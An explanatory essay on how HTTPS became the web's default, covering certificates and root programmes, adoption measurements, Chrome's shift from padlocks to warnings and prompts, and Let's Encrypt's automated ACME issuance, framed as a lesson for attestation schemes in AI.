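# How web encryption became the default, and what that shows about assurance for AI

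## What HTTPS certificates vouch for, and what it means to be the default

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. Netscape, the maker of an early browser, introduced it in the mid-1990s to protect card payments and passwords, but most of the web did not use it for the next two decades. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser loaded over HTTPS. By about 2020 nearly all of them did, and in October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS.

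Every HTTPS connection depends on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named domain such as example.org. Schemes for labelling AI-generated images, signing AI models and auditing AI developers also produce signed statements for other people to act on. On the web, such statements went from uncommon to nearly universal within a few years, and the change was well measured.

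### One page load, step by step

Plain HTTP sends everything as readable text. Anyone on the path between browser and server, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's wifi, can read and change the page. HTTPS sends the same messages through TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that first sets up an encrypted channel.

Some of the work happens before any visitor arrives. The site's operator generates a pair of keys: a private key that stays on the server and a public key that anyone may have. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private one, but cannot forge it. The operator then asks a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates which browsers accept, to certify the public key. The CA checks that whoever is asking controls the domain, for instance by having them put a particular file on the site, and signs the certificate.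 A visit then goes like this:

1. A user types the address. The browser looks up which server answers for that name and opens a connection to it.
2. The browser sends a greeting that contains a random number, the encryption methods it supports, its half of a key exchange and the name of the site it wants.
3. The server replies with its own half of the key exchange, its certificate, and a fresh signature over the messages so far. Certificates are public and anybody can copy one, but only the holder of the private key can produce that signature.
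4. The browser checks the fresh signature, then checks that the certificate names the right domain, that it has not expired, and that it comes from a CA on the browser's list. If a check fails, the user gets a full-page warning instead of the site.
5. Both sides combine the two halves into the same secret keys. The request, the page and any passwords now travel encrypted, with a check value on each piece that exposes any alteration.

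The browser follows a chain of signatures from a site's certificate to a root on its list. A CA signs everyday certificates with an intermediate key, and vouches for the intermediate with a root key that it keeps locked away. Browser and operating system makers ship the accepted roots with their software. For example, the free CA Let's Encrypt might sign a site's certificate with its intermediate R11, which it has signed with one of its roots. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of a 2025 survey of the web, found that three intermediates (R10 and R11 from Let's Encrypt, WE1 from Google's own CA) had signed certificates for about 61% of sites on mobile.

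A root programme consists of the list and the rules for getting onto it. A place on the list is valuable. The founders of Let's Encrypt considered buying an existing root, at an estimated price of $1–8 million (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). Anyone can generate a root key for free, so the money would have paid for acceptance by browsers. Instead, an established CA, IdenTrust, agreed to sign their intermediate certificate with its own accepted root.

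Browser makers can also withdraw that acceptance, even from CAs that have not misbehaved. Under the plan in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop accepting CA keys of a common type called P-256 on 15 March 2027, as part of a hurried move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to any site whose certificate chain includes such a key will then see a full-page warning unless the site's operator gets a new certificate, even if the operator has done nothing wrong.

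### What the channel protects, and what it leaves open

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections that HTTPS provides against attackers on the network. Confidentiality means nobody between the browser and the server can read the traffic. Integrity means nobody between them can change it without detection. Server authentication means the browser has reached a server entitled to use the domain name in the address bar.

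HTTPS gives incomplete protection even against network attackers. An eavesdropper can still see how much data passes, which is sometimes enough to infer its content, and can often read the site's name in the browser's first message to the server. HTTPS does not protect against other kinds of attacker. For example, if a flaw in the site's own code lets someone plant a malicious script in its pages, the server will deliver that script over the encrypted connection.

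A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. If a swindler registers a misspelt version of a bank's domain, the swindler controls that domain, so a CA can run its check correctly and still issue a certificate. The victim's connection to the swindler is then private, unaltered and authenticated, just as a connection to the real bank would be.

CAs also tried to sell certificates that identify who is behind a site. The check described above, now in use across the web, is called domain validation and covers only control of the domain. For organisation validation, a CA also examines business registration documents, and extended validation requires more checks. Aas and colleagues cite research that users neither noticed nor understood the difference, and browsers have since stopped displaying it. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found 4,186 extended-validation certificates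 in a crawl of the million most popular sites, down from a peak of 15,604 in 2020.

### The parts of an attestation

A certificate is one kind of attestation, which is a signed statement by an identifiable issuer that a particular thing has a particular property. Five roles are worth distinguishing, because schemes that look alike can differ in any of them.

- The issuer makes and signs the statement. For a certificate, this is the CA.
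- The subject is the thing the statement concerns, here a domain such as example.org.
- The property is what the issuer asserts about the subject: that a given public key belongs to it.
- The relying party acts on the statement. This is the person about to type a password, and the browser that will send it.
- The gatekeeper checks statements on behalf of many relying parties and can penalise their absence. On the web this is the browser, and behind it the company that runs the root programme.

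The arrangement is unusual in two ways. The property being certified is so narrow that software can verify it in seconds without judgement, so the whole job can be automated at both ends. The relying party also hardly takes part. Almost nobody reads a certificate, because the browser checks it and shows a warning only when something is wrong. Where an issuer charges, the site's operator pays, so the people who bear the risk of a careless check are not the issuer's customers. Somebody else has to hold issuers to a standard, and on the web that has mostly been the gatekeeper.

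### Four degrees of default

A practice is the default when it happens without anyone choosing it and its absence counts as the exception. People who call HTTPS the default may mean any of four different things.

In the weakest sense of "default", servers support HTTPS. A site uses HTTPS if the browser requests it, but a visitor who follows an old link beginning with "http:" still gets the unencrypted version.

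Felt and colleagues count a site as HTTPS "by default" when its server automatically redirects HTTP visitors to the HTTPS address. Browsers can also upgrade connections themselves, as Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Edge do. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) describes how Firefox came to try HTTPS before HTTP, after years of work on sites that caused endless loops of upgrading and downgrading. The weakness of this approach is that if HTTPS fails, the browser falls back to HTTP without warning the user, and an attacker on the network path can make HTTPS fail. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla found in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025) that about 14% of the loads Firefox tried to upgrade this way fell back.

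In the third degree, the browser warns the user when HTTPS is absent and waits for the user to decide whether to continue. Chrome now does this for public sites. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that its older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. The user can still click through. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, Chrome remembers that choice for 15 days and renews it at every visit, so somebody who regularly uses an unencrypted site may see the warning only once.

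The strictest degree is for the browser to refuse HTTP entirely. A site can already require this for its own domain through HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), which instructs the browser to use only HTTPS there. Because the browser must first receive that instruction, a first visit may still be unencrypted unless the domain is on a list of about 106,000 built into browsers. No major browser refuses HTTP for all sites. Kerschbaumer and colleagues think doing so is technically feasible but a bad idea, since it would cut off access to old sites that nobody maintains and to people's own routers.

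Fewer sites adopt each stricter level of protection. Of the 819,002 sites that responded to Helme's crawl in June 2026, 80% redirected to HTTPS, 31% sent an HSTS instruction, and about 6% sent one strict enough to qualify for the built-in list.

### The adoption record

HTTPS adoption is usually measured by the share of page navigations in Chrome that use it, which Google has published since 2015. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share was 30–45% in 2015, depending on the platform, rose to 95–99% around 2020, and then levelled off. Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (2017) reported that protected traffic on Android had risen from 42% to 64% in a year.

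HTTPS use has plateaued at 95%, and much of the remainder consists of visits to private addresses rather than to public sites that have not adopted it. Examples include the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1 and a company's internal site at a name like "intranet". A CA cannot certify these addresses in the ordinary way, because a certificate asserts that its holder controls the address. Millions of devices use 192.168.0.1, each on its own network, so there is no single owner whose control the CA could check.

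When Thompson and colleagues excluded private addresses, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. It rose most on Linux, presumably because so many developers and system administrators use it. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Firefox data, gathered from more than 140 million users over four weeks in early 2025. Of the page loads, 90.4% started as HTTPS, another 1.7% were upgraded to HTTPS, 5.5% went to local addresses, and 2.4% were plain HTTP to public sites. Local addresses therefore made up about 70% of the unencrypted loads, and without them the HTTPS share is about 97.5%.

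Private addresses are also the less worrying part of the remainder, since an attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit them. In the public part, Thompson and colleagues found many sites whose use of HTTP was nearly invisible because it lasted only an instant, to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. An attacker can still hijack the visit in that instant.

HTTPS use varies widely between countries. In the same Firefox data, 98.0% of page loads in Denmark used HTTPS, compared with 55.2% in Myanmar and 51.2% in Sudan. It is fair to call HTTPS "the default" for most people in rich countries, but much less so elsewhere.

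### Why the measurements disagree

Figures for HTTPS adoption from the years of fastest growth can look contradictory. Google (2016) reported that desktop Chrome users loaded just over half of their pages over HTTPS but spent two-thirds of their time on those pages. A few months later, Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, looked for a single number to describe HTTPS adoption and concluded that none existed.

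They illustrate the problem with two imaginary users, Alice and Bob, who both search for "cats" on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the first nine results, which are all HTTP pages. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and the results nine times, and 10% of her page loads are HTTPS. Bob reads the same pages in the same order, but he opens them in the same window as Google and presses the back button to return to the search results. This reloads Google each time, so 50% of his page loads are HTTPS.

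Counting time avoids this problem but gives more weight to sites that people leave open all day, such as webmail and social networks, which tended to adopt HTTPS early. Page-load counts also depend on whether moving around inside a site counts as a new load, since an hour on Facebook may involve one page load in the strict sense but many changes of view. Counting servers gives a hobbyist's site the same weight as YouTube.

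| Measure, early 2017 | Share on HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| The same, counting moves within a site | 77% |
| Time spent, Chrome on Windows, United States | 76% |
| Time spent, Chrome on Android, United States | 55% |
| Web traffic by volume on a Japanese backbone link | about 40% |
| 100 top non-Google sites, redirecting to HTTPS | 44% |
| Million-site list, supporting HTTPS | 40% |
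| Million-site list, redirecting to HTTPS | 10% |

These figures all come from Felt and colleagues. The widest gap, between three-quarters of browsing time and a tenth of sites, exists because web use is concentrated on a few sites. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of one internet provider's traffic, found that 20 domains carried about 85% of all HTTPS data in 2016, and that Google and Facebook alone carried about 65%. When a handful of companies switched to HTTPS, the figures for users' browsing jumped, although most site operators had done nothing. Felt and colleagues suggest that Android lagged because phone users reach the largest companies' services through apps and use the browser for smaller sites.

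Even the server counts have to be read carefully. In a list of the world's 100 most popular sites, 87% supported HTTPS but only 23% redirected to it. Twenty of the hundred were national versions of Google, which didn't count as redirecting to HTTPS because google.com first sent visitors to www.google.com over HTTP.

Page loads and time measure how exposed users are, while server counts measure how many operators have acted and are the better guide to whether a practice has spread beyond a few large firms. By server count, the web was late to adopt HTTPS. Felt and colleagues expected the top sites to be almost entirely HTTPS within a year and a half, but expected smaller sites to take five more years unless there was a breakthrough in tools or hosting. The smaller sites moved faster than that. By March 2020, Helme counted 528,498 sites that redirected to HTTPS in a list of a million, up from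 62,043 in August 2015.

### Why encryption stayed optional for two decades

The technology for web encryption was available from the mid-1990s, and price is part of the reason it took so long to become the default. In 2015 the five largest CAs that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain and $766 for one covering all its subdomains, according to Aas and colleagues. Those prices were trivial for a bank but a deterrent for a club or a personal blog. Price can't be the only reason, though, because one CA, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011. It charged for cancelling them, which became a problem in 2014 when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their keys.

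The labour was probably as great an obstacle. An administrator had to generate keys with obscure commands, prove control of the domain by hand, wait (sometimes for days), and then configure the server, which alone often took more than an hour. They had to repeat this every year or so. Mistakes were common and could leave a site worse off than if it had never tried HTTPS. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found only 45% of certificates correctly configured, and about 13% set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site at all. About a fifth of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them.

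Many also believed, with some reason, that encryption would make sites slow. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times over HTTP and 20 times over HTTPS. On a 3G phone connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90% of sites; on fibre, it did so for 40%. The handshake contributed to the delay, since a full one at the time needed two extra round trips between browser and server before any content could flow. On fibre, nearly half of the sites spent longer setting up connections over HTTPS, though Naylor and colleagues did not estimate how much of the total delay this explained. The computing load on servers, which operators also feared, was small; Gmail's engineers had put it at under 1% of processor time.

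HTTPS also had other costs for some businesses. Encryption stops network operators from keeping copies of popular files close to users, and companies that send large amounts of video had built their systems to deliver it cheaply over unencrypted connections. Watson (2014), a Netflix engineer, wrote to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that it was unreasonable to expect a standards decision alone to overcome such large costs. He added that Netflix's video files were already encrypted on the server and that the company used HTTPS for account and card details.

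Third-party content also held sites back. Browsers block an HTTPS page from loading scripts over plain HTTP, since one tampered script can take over the whole page. A site that relied on advertising therefore could not switch until its advertising and analytics suppliers had. Felt and colleagues counted 262 requests to 41 sources on the Washington Post's home page. This obstacle eased fairly late. *WhoTracks.Me* (2018), a study of online tracking, found that the share of sites with all their third-party content on HTTPS rose from 57% to 81% over about a year, with news sites still behind.

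A lack of demand lay behind all of these barriers. Operators bore the expense, work and risk of HTTPS, while the benefit went to visitors, who could not see an eavesdropper and so did not miss the protection. Few users asked for it even when it was free. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million people have ever turned on the Firefox setting that requires HTTPS, and about a third of them turned it off again. Indifference also outlasted the other barriers. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind the most remaining HTTP traffic and found that many had simply not got round to switching, though it was not especially hard.

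## Browser warnings: from rewarding encryption to penalising its absence

Visitors did not ask for encryption, so pressure on site operators had to come from elsewhere. Browser makers were well placed to apply it because a browser can tell whether each page was sent over an encrypted connection, and its maker decides how to show this to users.

A browser maker can use a badge, a passive warning or an interruption. A badge, such as the padlock beside an HTTPS address, marks a page as protected. A passive warning, such as the words "Not secure" beside an HTTP address, marks a page as unprotected but lets it load as usual. With an interruption, the browser asks the user's permission before loading the page.

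Adoption depends on how much a site loses by staying on HTTP. A badge for encrypted sites harms an HTTP site only if visitors notice that the badge is missing. A passive warning shows every visitor an unflattering label, though many will overlook it. A warning that interrupts visitors is hard to overlook, and some will presumably turn back. Between 2017 and 2026, Chrome removed its badges, labelled all HTTP pages, and finally began to interrupt visitors.

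### What users made of the padlock

Browsers have shown a padlock on HTTPS pages since the early versions of Netscape. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), HTTPS was once so rare that Internet Explorer popped up an alert to tell users their connection used it.

A padlock protects people only if they notice when it is missing and know what its absence means. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) used a Chrome extension to test whether people understood the browser's security symbols. When a volunteer visited an ordinary site, the extension showed a picture of the address bar with the security symbol circled and asked what the symbol meant. Of the 733 people who answered about the green padlock, nearly all mentioned security in some form. Another 596 people answered about the white page symbol that Chrome then used for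 HTTP, and only 21.2% said it meant the page was not secure. Slightly more (23.8%) described the menu that opens when you click the symbol, 6.8% thought it meant that the site had no logo of its own, and 1.5% thought it meant the page was secure. About 90% of the respondents were men, and many had come from technology news sites, so the general public would probably have done worse.

Laboratory evidence on whether people notice browser security signs is mixed. Felt and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which most participants looked at the padlock during common online tasks, and an online banking study in which nobody withheld a password when the bank's login page came over HTTP. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick objected that the banking study didn't properly account for how taking part in research affects behaviour, and so overstated how often people ignore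 such signs in real life. The objection is reasonable, since people in a laboratory may assume that the researchers will protect them from harm.

Users who do notice the padlock tend to read too much into it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Each user saw a padlock by the address, a "tune" icon (a pair of sliders, which usually stands for settings), or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, against 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. The padlock therefore made people more likely to trust the shop, although it carries no information about whether the shop is trustworthy.

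At the end of the survey, the researchers asked what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% chose a secure connection along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other meanings, such as protection from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Among people who had mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

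The gap between 74% and 50% is probably larger than any effect on real shopping, because asking people about trustworthiness prompts them to look for signs of it. Even so, only 44% of those shown the padlock mentioned it. In the group with no icon, about a quarter remarked on the missing padlock. Of these, 17% would have continued with the order, compared with 61% of the others in that group.

By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which more participants clicked on phishing links or gave up passwords when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. The FBI was telling the public not to treat the padlock as a sign of safety. In September 2023 Google replaced Chrome's padlock with the tune icon on desktop and Android. It planned to remove the padlock altogether on iPhones, where users couldn't tap it. The Chromium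 Blog reported that in a trial of the new icon, users opened the site controls behind it more often and expressed no confusion.

### The field experiment on company names

Extended validation was an attempt to give users a better signal than the padlock alone. CAs charged more for these certificates and spent days or weeks checking the buyer, and browsers displayed the buyer's legal name beside the padlock. In theory, a scammer copying PayPal's site could not get a certificate in PayPal's name, so a careful user would notice the missing name and leave.

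Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this by hiding the name on genuine sites. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome did so for a random 1% of users of the standard version, while another 1% served as the control group. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser. Users in the first group saw the familiar page and a padlock but no name, as they would on a perfect copy of the site.

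| Behaviour on pages with extended validation | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

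Only the last difference is statistically significant. People who saw the name opened the information panel about ten times as often, but once they had opened it, they were much less likely to do anything with it. Some may have been curious, and others may have clicked the name by accident because it was a large target.

The researchers also looked at the 20 most visited sites with such certificates. After correcting for 60 tests, they found an effect at one site, which users visited 14.3 times on average with the name hidden and 18.6 times with it shown. That comparison doesn't adjust for how much each group browsed overall, so it is weak evidence that the name mattered there.

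The experiment covered only pages where nothing else looked wrong. Somebody already suspicious of an odd web address might still have checked for the company name. Users may also have reacted in ways Chrome did not record, such as typing a throwaway password. But the certificates' main selling point was that users would notice when the name was missing, and there was almost no sign that they did in ordinary browsing.

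People did not do much better when the name was present but wrong. One known trick was to register a company with the same name in another country and get a valid certificate for it, which the browser would display with that country's code. In an online survey, the same researchers showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one, with the country code correct, missing, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Participants' comfort with logging in did not differ significantly between the versions. At most 8% of any American group remarked on a strange code, and one participant who did still thought the page looked genuine, writing "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

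Even a genuine name could mislead. The legal entity behind the finance site mint.com, for example, was called Intuit Inc. The researchers then tested several ways of making the web address easier to read on a suspicious-looking Google login page, but none made a significant difference. They concluded that full-page warnings about problems were more promising than reassuring marks in the address bar.

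### Labelling what lacks protection

Chrome's security team had come to a similar view of the padlock some years before. In December 2014, Palmer (2014) proposed on several developers' mailing lists that browsers gradually start marking HTTP pages as insecure. In the last stage of the plan, set out in Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, browsers would stop marking HTTPS pages at all, because HTTPS would by then be so common that only pages without it would need a mark.

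The difficulty was deciding when to start. The plan suggested, as rough thresholds, that browsers might mark HTTP as "dubious" once more than 65% of use was secure, and as "non-secure" above 75%. One participant, whose message Gaynor (2014) quoted in a reply, hoped that any warning would be very subtle, because otherwise it would drive a lot of traffic away from websites. Chew (2014), who worked at Mozilla, had nearly the opposite concern. She argued that a passive label would change nothing if users saw it 42% of the time, or 67% of the time in Firefox. She wanted browsers to wait until users would see it less than 5% of the time, and preferably less than 1%.

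Google's *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016) cited research finding that users don't take a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they become blind to warnings that appear too often. Chrome therefore began with warnings on a small class of pages where the danger was easy to explain, and extended them to more pages as HTTPS spread. A speaker at Google's 2017 developer conference gave the same reason for moving in stages, according to Justia (2017).

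| Date | Change in Chrome | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages with password or card fields | Passive warning |
| October 2017 | The same label when a user types anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode | Passive warning |
| July 2018 | The label on all HTTP pages | Passive warning |
| September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from HTTPS pages | Badge withdrawn |
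| October 2018 | The label turns red when a user types into an HTTP page | Passive warning |
| 2022 | Optional setting asks before opening an HTTP site | Interruption |
| September 2023 | The tune icon replaces the padlock | Badge withdrawn |
| April 2026 | The 2022 setting, for public sites, becomes the default for users of Enhanced Safe Browsing | Interruption |
| October 2026 | The same setting becomes the default for everyone | Interruption |

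Like Chrome, Firefox started with passwords. In January 2016, Mozilla began adding a warning to Firefox about password requests over HTTP, as SecurityWeek reported.

The label's wording affected how safe people said they would feel. When Felt and colleagues tested 21 combinations of icon and text on 6,462 Americans, 40% said they would feel "not at all safe" on a page marked with a black circle and the word "http", compared with 58% when the text beside the circle was "Not secure". The designers also wanted Chrome to mark an HTTPS page with a minor fault, such as an image loaded over HTTP, no worse than a plain HTTP page. Sites often have such faults while switching to HTTPS, and a harsher mark would discourage operators from trying.

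Schechter (2017) reports in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* that the share of desktop navigations to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23% within about three months of the first labels. The figure has no comparison group, and sites were moving to HTTPS anyway, so the labels may have caused only part of the drop.

Chrome decided to label every HTTP page without waiting for anything close to Chew's 5%. When the team announced that step in February 2018, HTTPS protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android and over 78% on Macs and Chromebooks, according to Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018). Firefox's figure that day was 69.7% of page loads, according to the timeline accompanying Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust*. All three figures were above the lower of the two thresholds from 2014, but only the one for Macs and Chromebooks was above the higher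 threshold, although the measures are not quite the same.

When the labels arrived on 24 July 2018, users could expect to see one on perhaps three pages in ten. That is frequent enough for people to stop noticing them, so Chrome held back its stronger signal. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, wrote that HTTP had been too common to show a strong red warning on every HTTP page. Even in October 2018, the red warning appeared only when someone typed into an HTTP page.

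### Why interruptions had to follow adoption

A passive warning, whatever its colour, comes too late to prevent exposure and can go unnoticed. DeBlasio and colleagues also point out that a browser cannot display it for an HTTP address that redirects immediately. A warning that interrupts the user avoids all three problems, because the browser asks the user before it sends anything over HTTP. But it takes up the user's time every time it appears, including the vast majority of cases in which no attacker is present.

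A browser that interrupts every insecure navigation will interrupt users less often as more sites adopt HTTPS. In 2015, HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of navigations in Chrome, so someone who opened 100 pages a day would have seen 55–70 prompts. By 2025, about 1 in 50 navigations was insecure, and the same person would have seen about two.

At the 2015 rate, the prompt would have annoyed people without protecting them. People who must click "continue" on most pages soon do it without reading, so they would also have clicked through on the one page that was under attack. Many would have switched the feature off or changed browser. Each stricter signal therefore became practical only after most sites had moved to encryption, though the earlier signals may have contributed to that move.

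Even two prompts a day would be a lot, and Chrome cut the number further by exempting private addresses and remembering which sites a user has allowed. On Linux in 2025, the exemption alone reduced the share of navigations that would trigger a prompt from about one in six to about one in thirty.

Before committing to the change, the team tested it by turning the setting on for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141, released in 2025. Thompson and colleagues reported in *HTTPS by default* that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. The setting had by then been available as an option for three years, but people who sought it out were probably unusually tolerant of warnings, so their use of it didn't show how ordinary users would react.

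The setting was due to become the default in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had opted into Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that it was on for everyone. The prompt explains the danger and lets users go back or continue. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, notes that users can still turn it off in the security settings.

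Early figures from the rollout are lower than the limits reported from the trial. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes the Chrome team as saying that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more, with lower rates on phones. For most people, the prompt is now rare enough to meet the strict standard that Chew set for a mere label in 2014. However, the figures don't show how many users turn back when they see the prompt, which determines how much protection it gives.

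Google says Chrome is the first browser to do this by default and hopes others will follow. Firefox has a similar setting, but it is off by default.

### Objections to the warnings

The sequence of warnings gave browser makers considerable power over other people's sites. Changing an icon can alter how visitors regard a business that has done nothing differently. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, replacing the padlock cut the share of people willing to order from a legitimate shop by 21 percentage points. No legislature or standards body had to approve the change. If people reacted the same way when actually shopping, one company's design decision would have cost honest shops many sales.

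Google's defenders can point out that the Chrome team published its plan in 2014, asked for comments, and announced most steps months ahead, with a year's notice of the final one. Chrome also applies a mechanical test, labelling a page by how it arrived, regardless of who owns it. What the label implies is true, since anyone on the network path can read or change an HTTP page. This is a good defence against the charge of favouritism but a weaker one against the charge of concentrated power, because Google remains free to ignore the comments it asks for, and the next rule it enforces might involve more judgement than checking whether a connection uses TLS.

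Old sites raise a different problem, because many have nobody left to install a certificate. Their authors have died, moved on or lost their passwords, leaving behind course notes, fan sites and the records of defunct societies. Most of these pages don't ask for passwords, and a reader may easily take "Not secure" as a judgement on their contents. The prompts also affect some readers more than others. A historian who looks at forty such sites once each sees forty prompts, while somebody who uses one old site every day sees a single prompt.

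An HTTP connection is risky even when the page's contents are harmless, because an attacker on the network can replace a page of course notes with one that tries to infect the reader's computer. Thompson and colleagues write that attackers have already used insecure HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack. A single insecure navigation is enough. The prompt still lets readers open these pages, which is the main reason to prefer it to refusing HTTP outright. An archive that is still maintained can also serve copies of old pages from its own HTTPS address.

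The objection with the least satisfactory answer comes from places with slow connections. Suppose thirty pupils at a school share a one-megabit-per-second satellite link and all open the same two-megabyte page. Over HTTP, a shared cache in the school can fetch the page once, in about 16 seconds, and hand out copies. Over HTTPS, the cache cannot read the traffic, so the link has to carry the page thirty times, which takes eight minutes. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of sites on servers around the world, don't help much because their servers are on the far side of the slow link.

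The school can get its cache back by installing its own root certificate on every machine, which lets the cache decrypt the traffic. But the cache can then also read the pupils' passwords, and this doesn't work for phones that people bring from home. Offering an HTTP version of a site for such readers doesn't help much either, because Chrome now tries HTTPS first and uses it whenever it works. Supporters of HTTPS can fairly reply that a cache able to copy pages can also alter them, and that readers in poor countries need protection from their networks as much as anybody. But that protection is a greater burden on them than on people with fast connections. They probably also see more of the prompts, since HTTPS is much less common in countries such as Sudan and Myanmar, so the median for all Chrome users is a poor guide to how many they see.

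## Free, automated certificates

A warning label gives a site's operator a reason to switch to HTTPS but doesn't make switching cheaper or easier. Let's Encrypt had opened to the public on 3 December 2015, before Chrome's first labels appeared in January 2017. It offered free certificates and removed most of the work involved.

Suppose a chess club has a site, chessclub.example, on a small rented server, and the club's treasurer looks after it in the evenings. In mid-2015 she would first have had to choose a CA. Aas and colleagues found that the largest CAs charged between $69 (GoDaddy) and $399 (Symantec) for a basic one-year certificate, although browsers treated all the certificates alike. CAs also bundled in security scans and warranties, which made the offers so hard to compare that review sites appeared to help buyers. Symantec charged $597 a year more for a certificate on a newer type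 of key. After paying, the treasurer would still have had to do the manual work, and to repeat it a year later.

### One certificate, step by step

Let's Encrypt replaced this routine with an exchange of messages between two programs. The rules for the exchange are called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), and the internet standards body IETF later published them as an open standard. The treasurer installs an ACME client on the club's server. She might choose Certbot, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote for people who run their own servers. She starts it once, and the rest happens without her:

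1. The client generates a pair of keys for an account and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt. It signs all its later requests with the private key, so the account needs no password. Nobody asks for proof of the treasurer's identity or for a card number.
2. The client sends an order listing the names that the certificate should cover, here chessclub.example and www.chessclub.example.
3. For each name, Let's Encrypt sends back a random token and a list of challenges, which are ways to use the token to prove control of the name.
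4. The client chooses the HTTP challenge. It puts a file containing the token at a fixed place on the site, under /.well-known/acme-challenge/, and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file over plain HTTP, as any visitor could. If the token is right, whoever holds the account key can evidently put files on the site, and Let's Encrypt accepts that as control of the domain.
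6. The client generates a second pair of keys, this time for the site, and sends the public key with a signing request. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and returns it.
7. Certbot installs the certificate by editing the web server's settings. It then tests the new settings, and restores the old ones if a test fails.
8. Some weeks before the certificate expires, the client goes back to step 2. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the client simply orders a new certificate.

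The client can also prove control by adding a record for the domain to the DNS, the internet's directory of names, or by having the server answer a special TLS connection. Over 90 days in 2019, clients completed 266 million challenges, 86% of them with a file and 13% with a DNS record. Let's Encrypt requires the DNS method for a certificate that covers every subdomain, because anyone who can edit a domain's DNS records could create those subdomains anyway.

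No cryptography protects the check, and this weakness is hard to remove because the check takes place before the site has a certificate. An attacker who can divert traffic between Let's Encrypt and the club's server can supply the file themselves and get a certificate for the club's domain. To defend against this, Let's Encrypt makes the request from several parts of the internet at once, since an attacker who can divert traffic on one route often can't do so on the others. It planned to increase the number of requests from five to seven on 10 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).

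A challenge can also be flawed in its design. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that an older type of TLS challenge was unsafe at many hosting companies because they let customers upload certificates for domains they did not own. One customer could then pass the check for another customer's site on the same server. Let's Encrypt switched the challenge off immediately and later replaced it.

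### Who pays for a free certificate

Automation made it possible to give certificates away. By 2019, Let's Encrypt was issuing up to a million free certificates a day, which a CA that pays staff to review each application cannot do. Let's Encrypt's software doesn't let employees issue certificates by hand or make exceptions, which also prevents some of the human errors that have led other CAs to issue certificates to the wrong people.

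The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, spent about $3.0 million in 2018, roughly two-thirds of it on staff, mainly engineers and administrators. Staff spending hardly grew with the number of certificates. At the start of 2019 Let's Encrypt's certificates covered 155 million names, so each name cost about two cents a year, not counting donated services and hosting.

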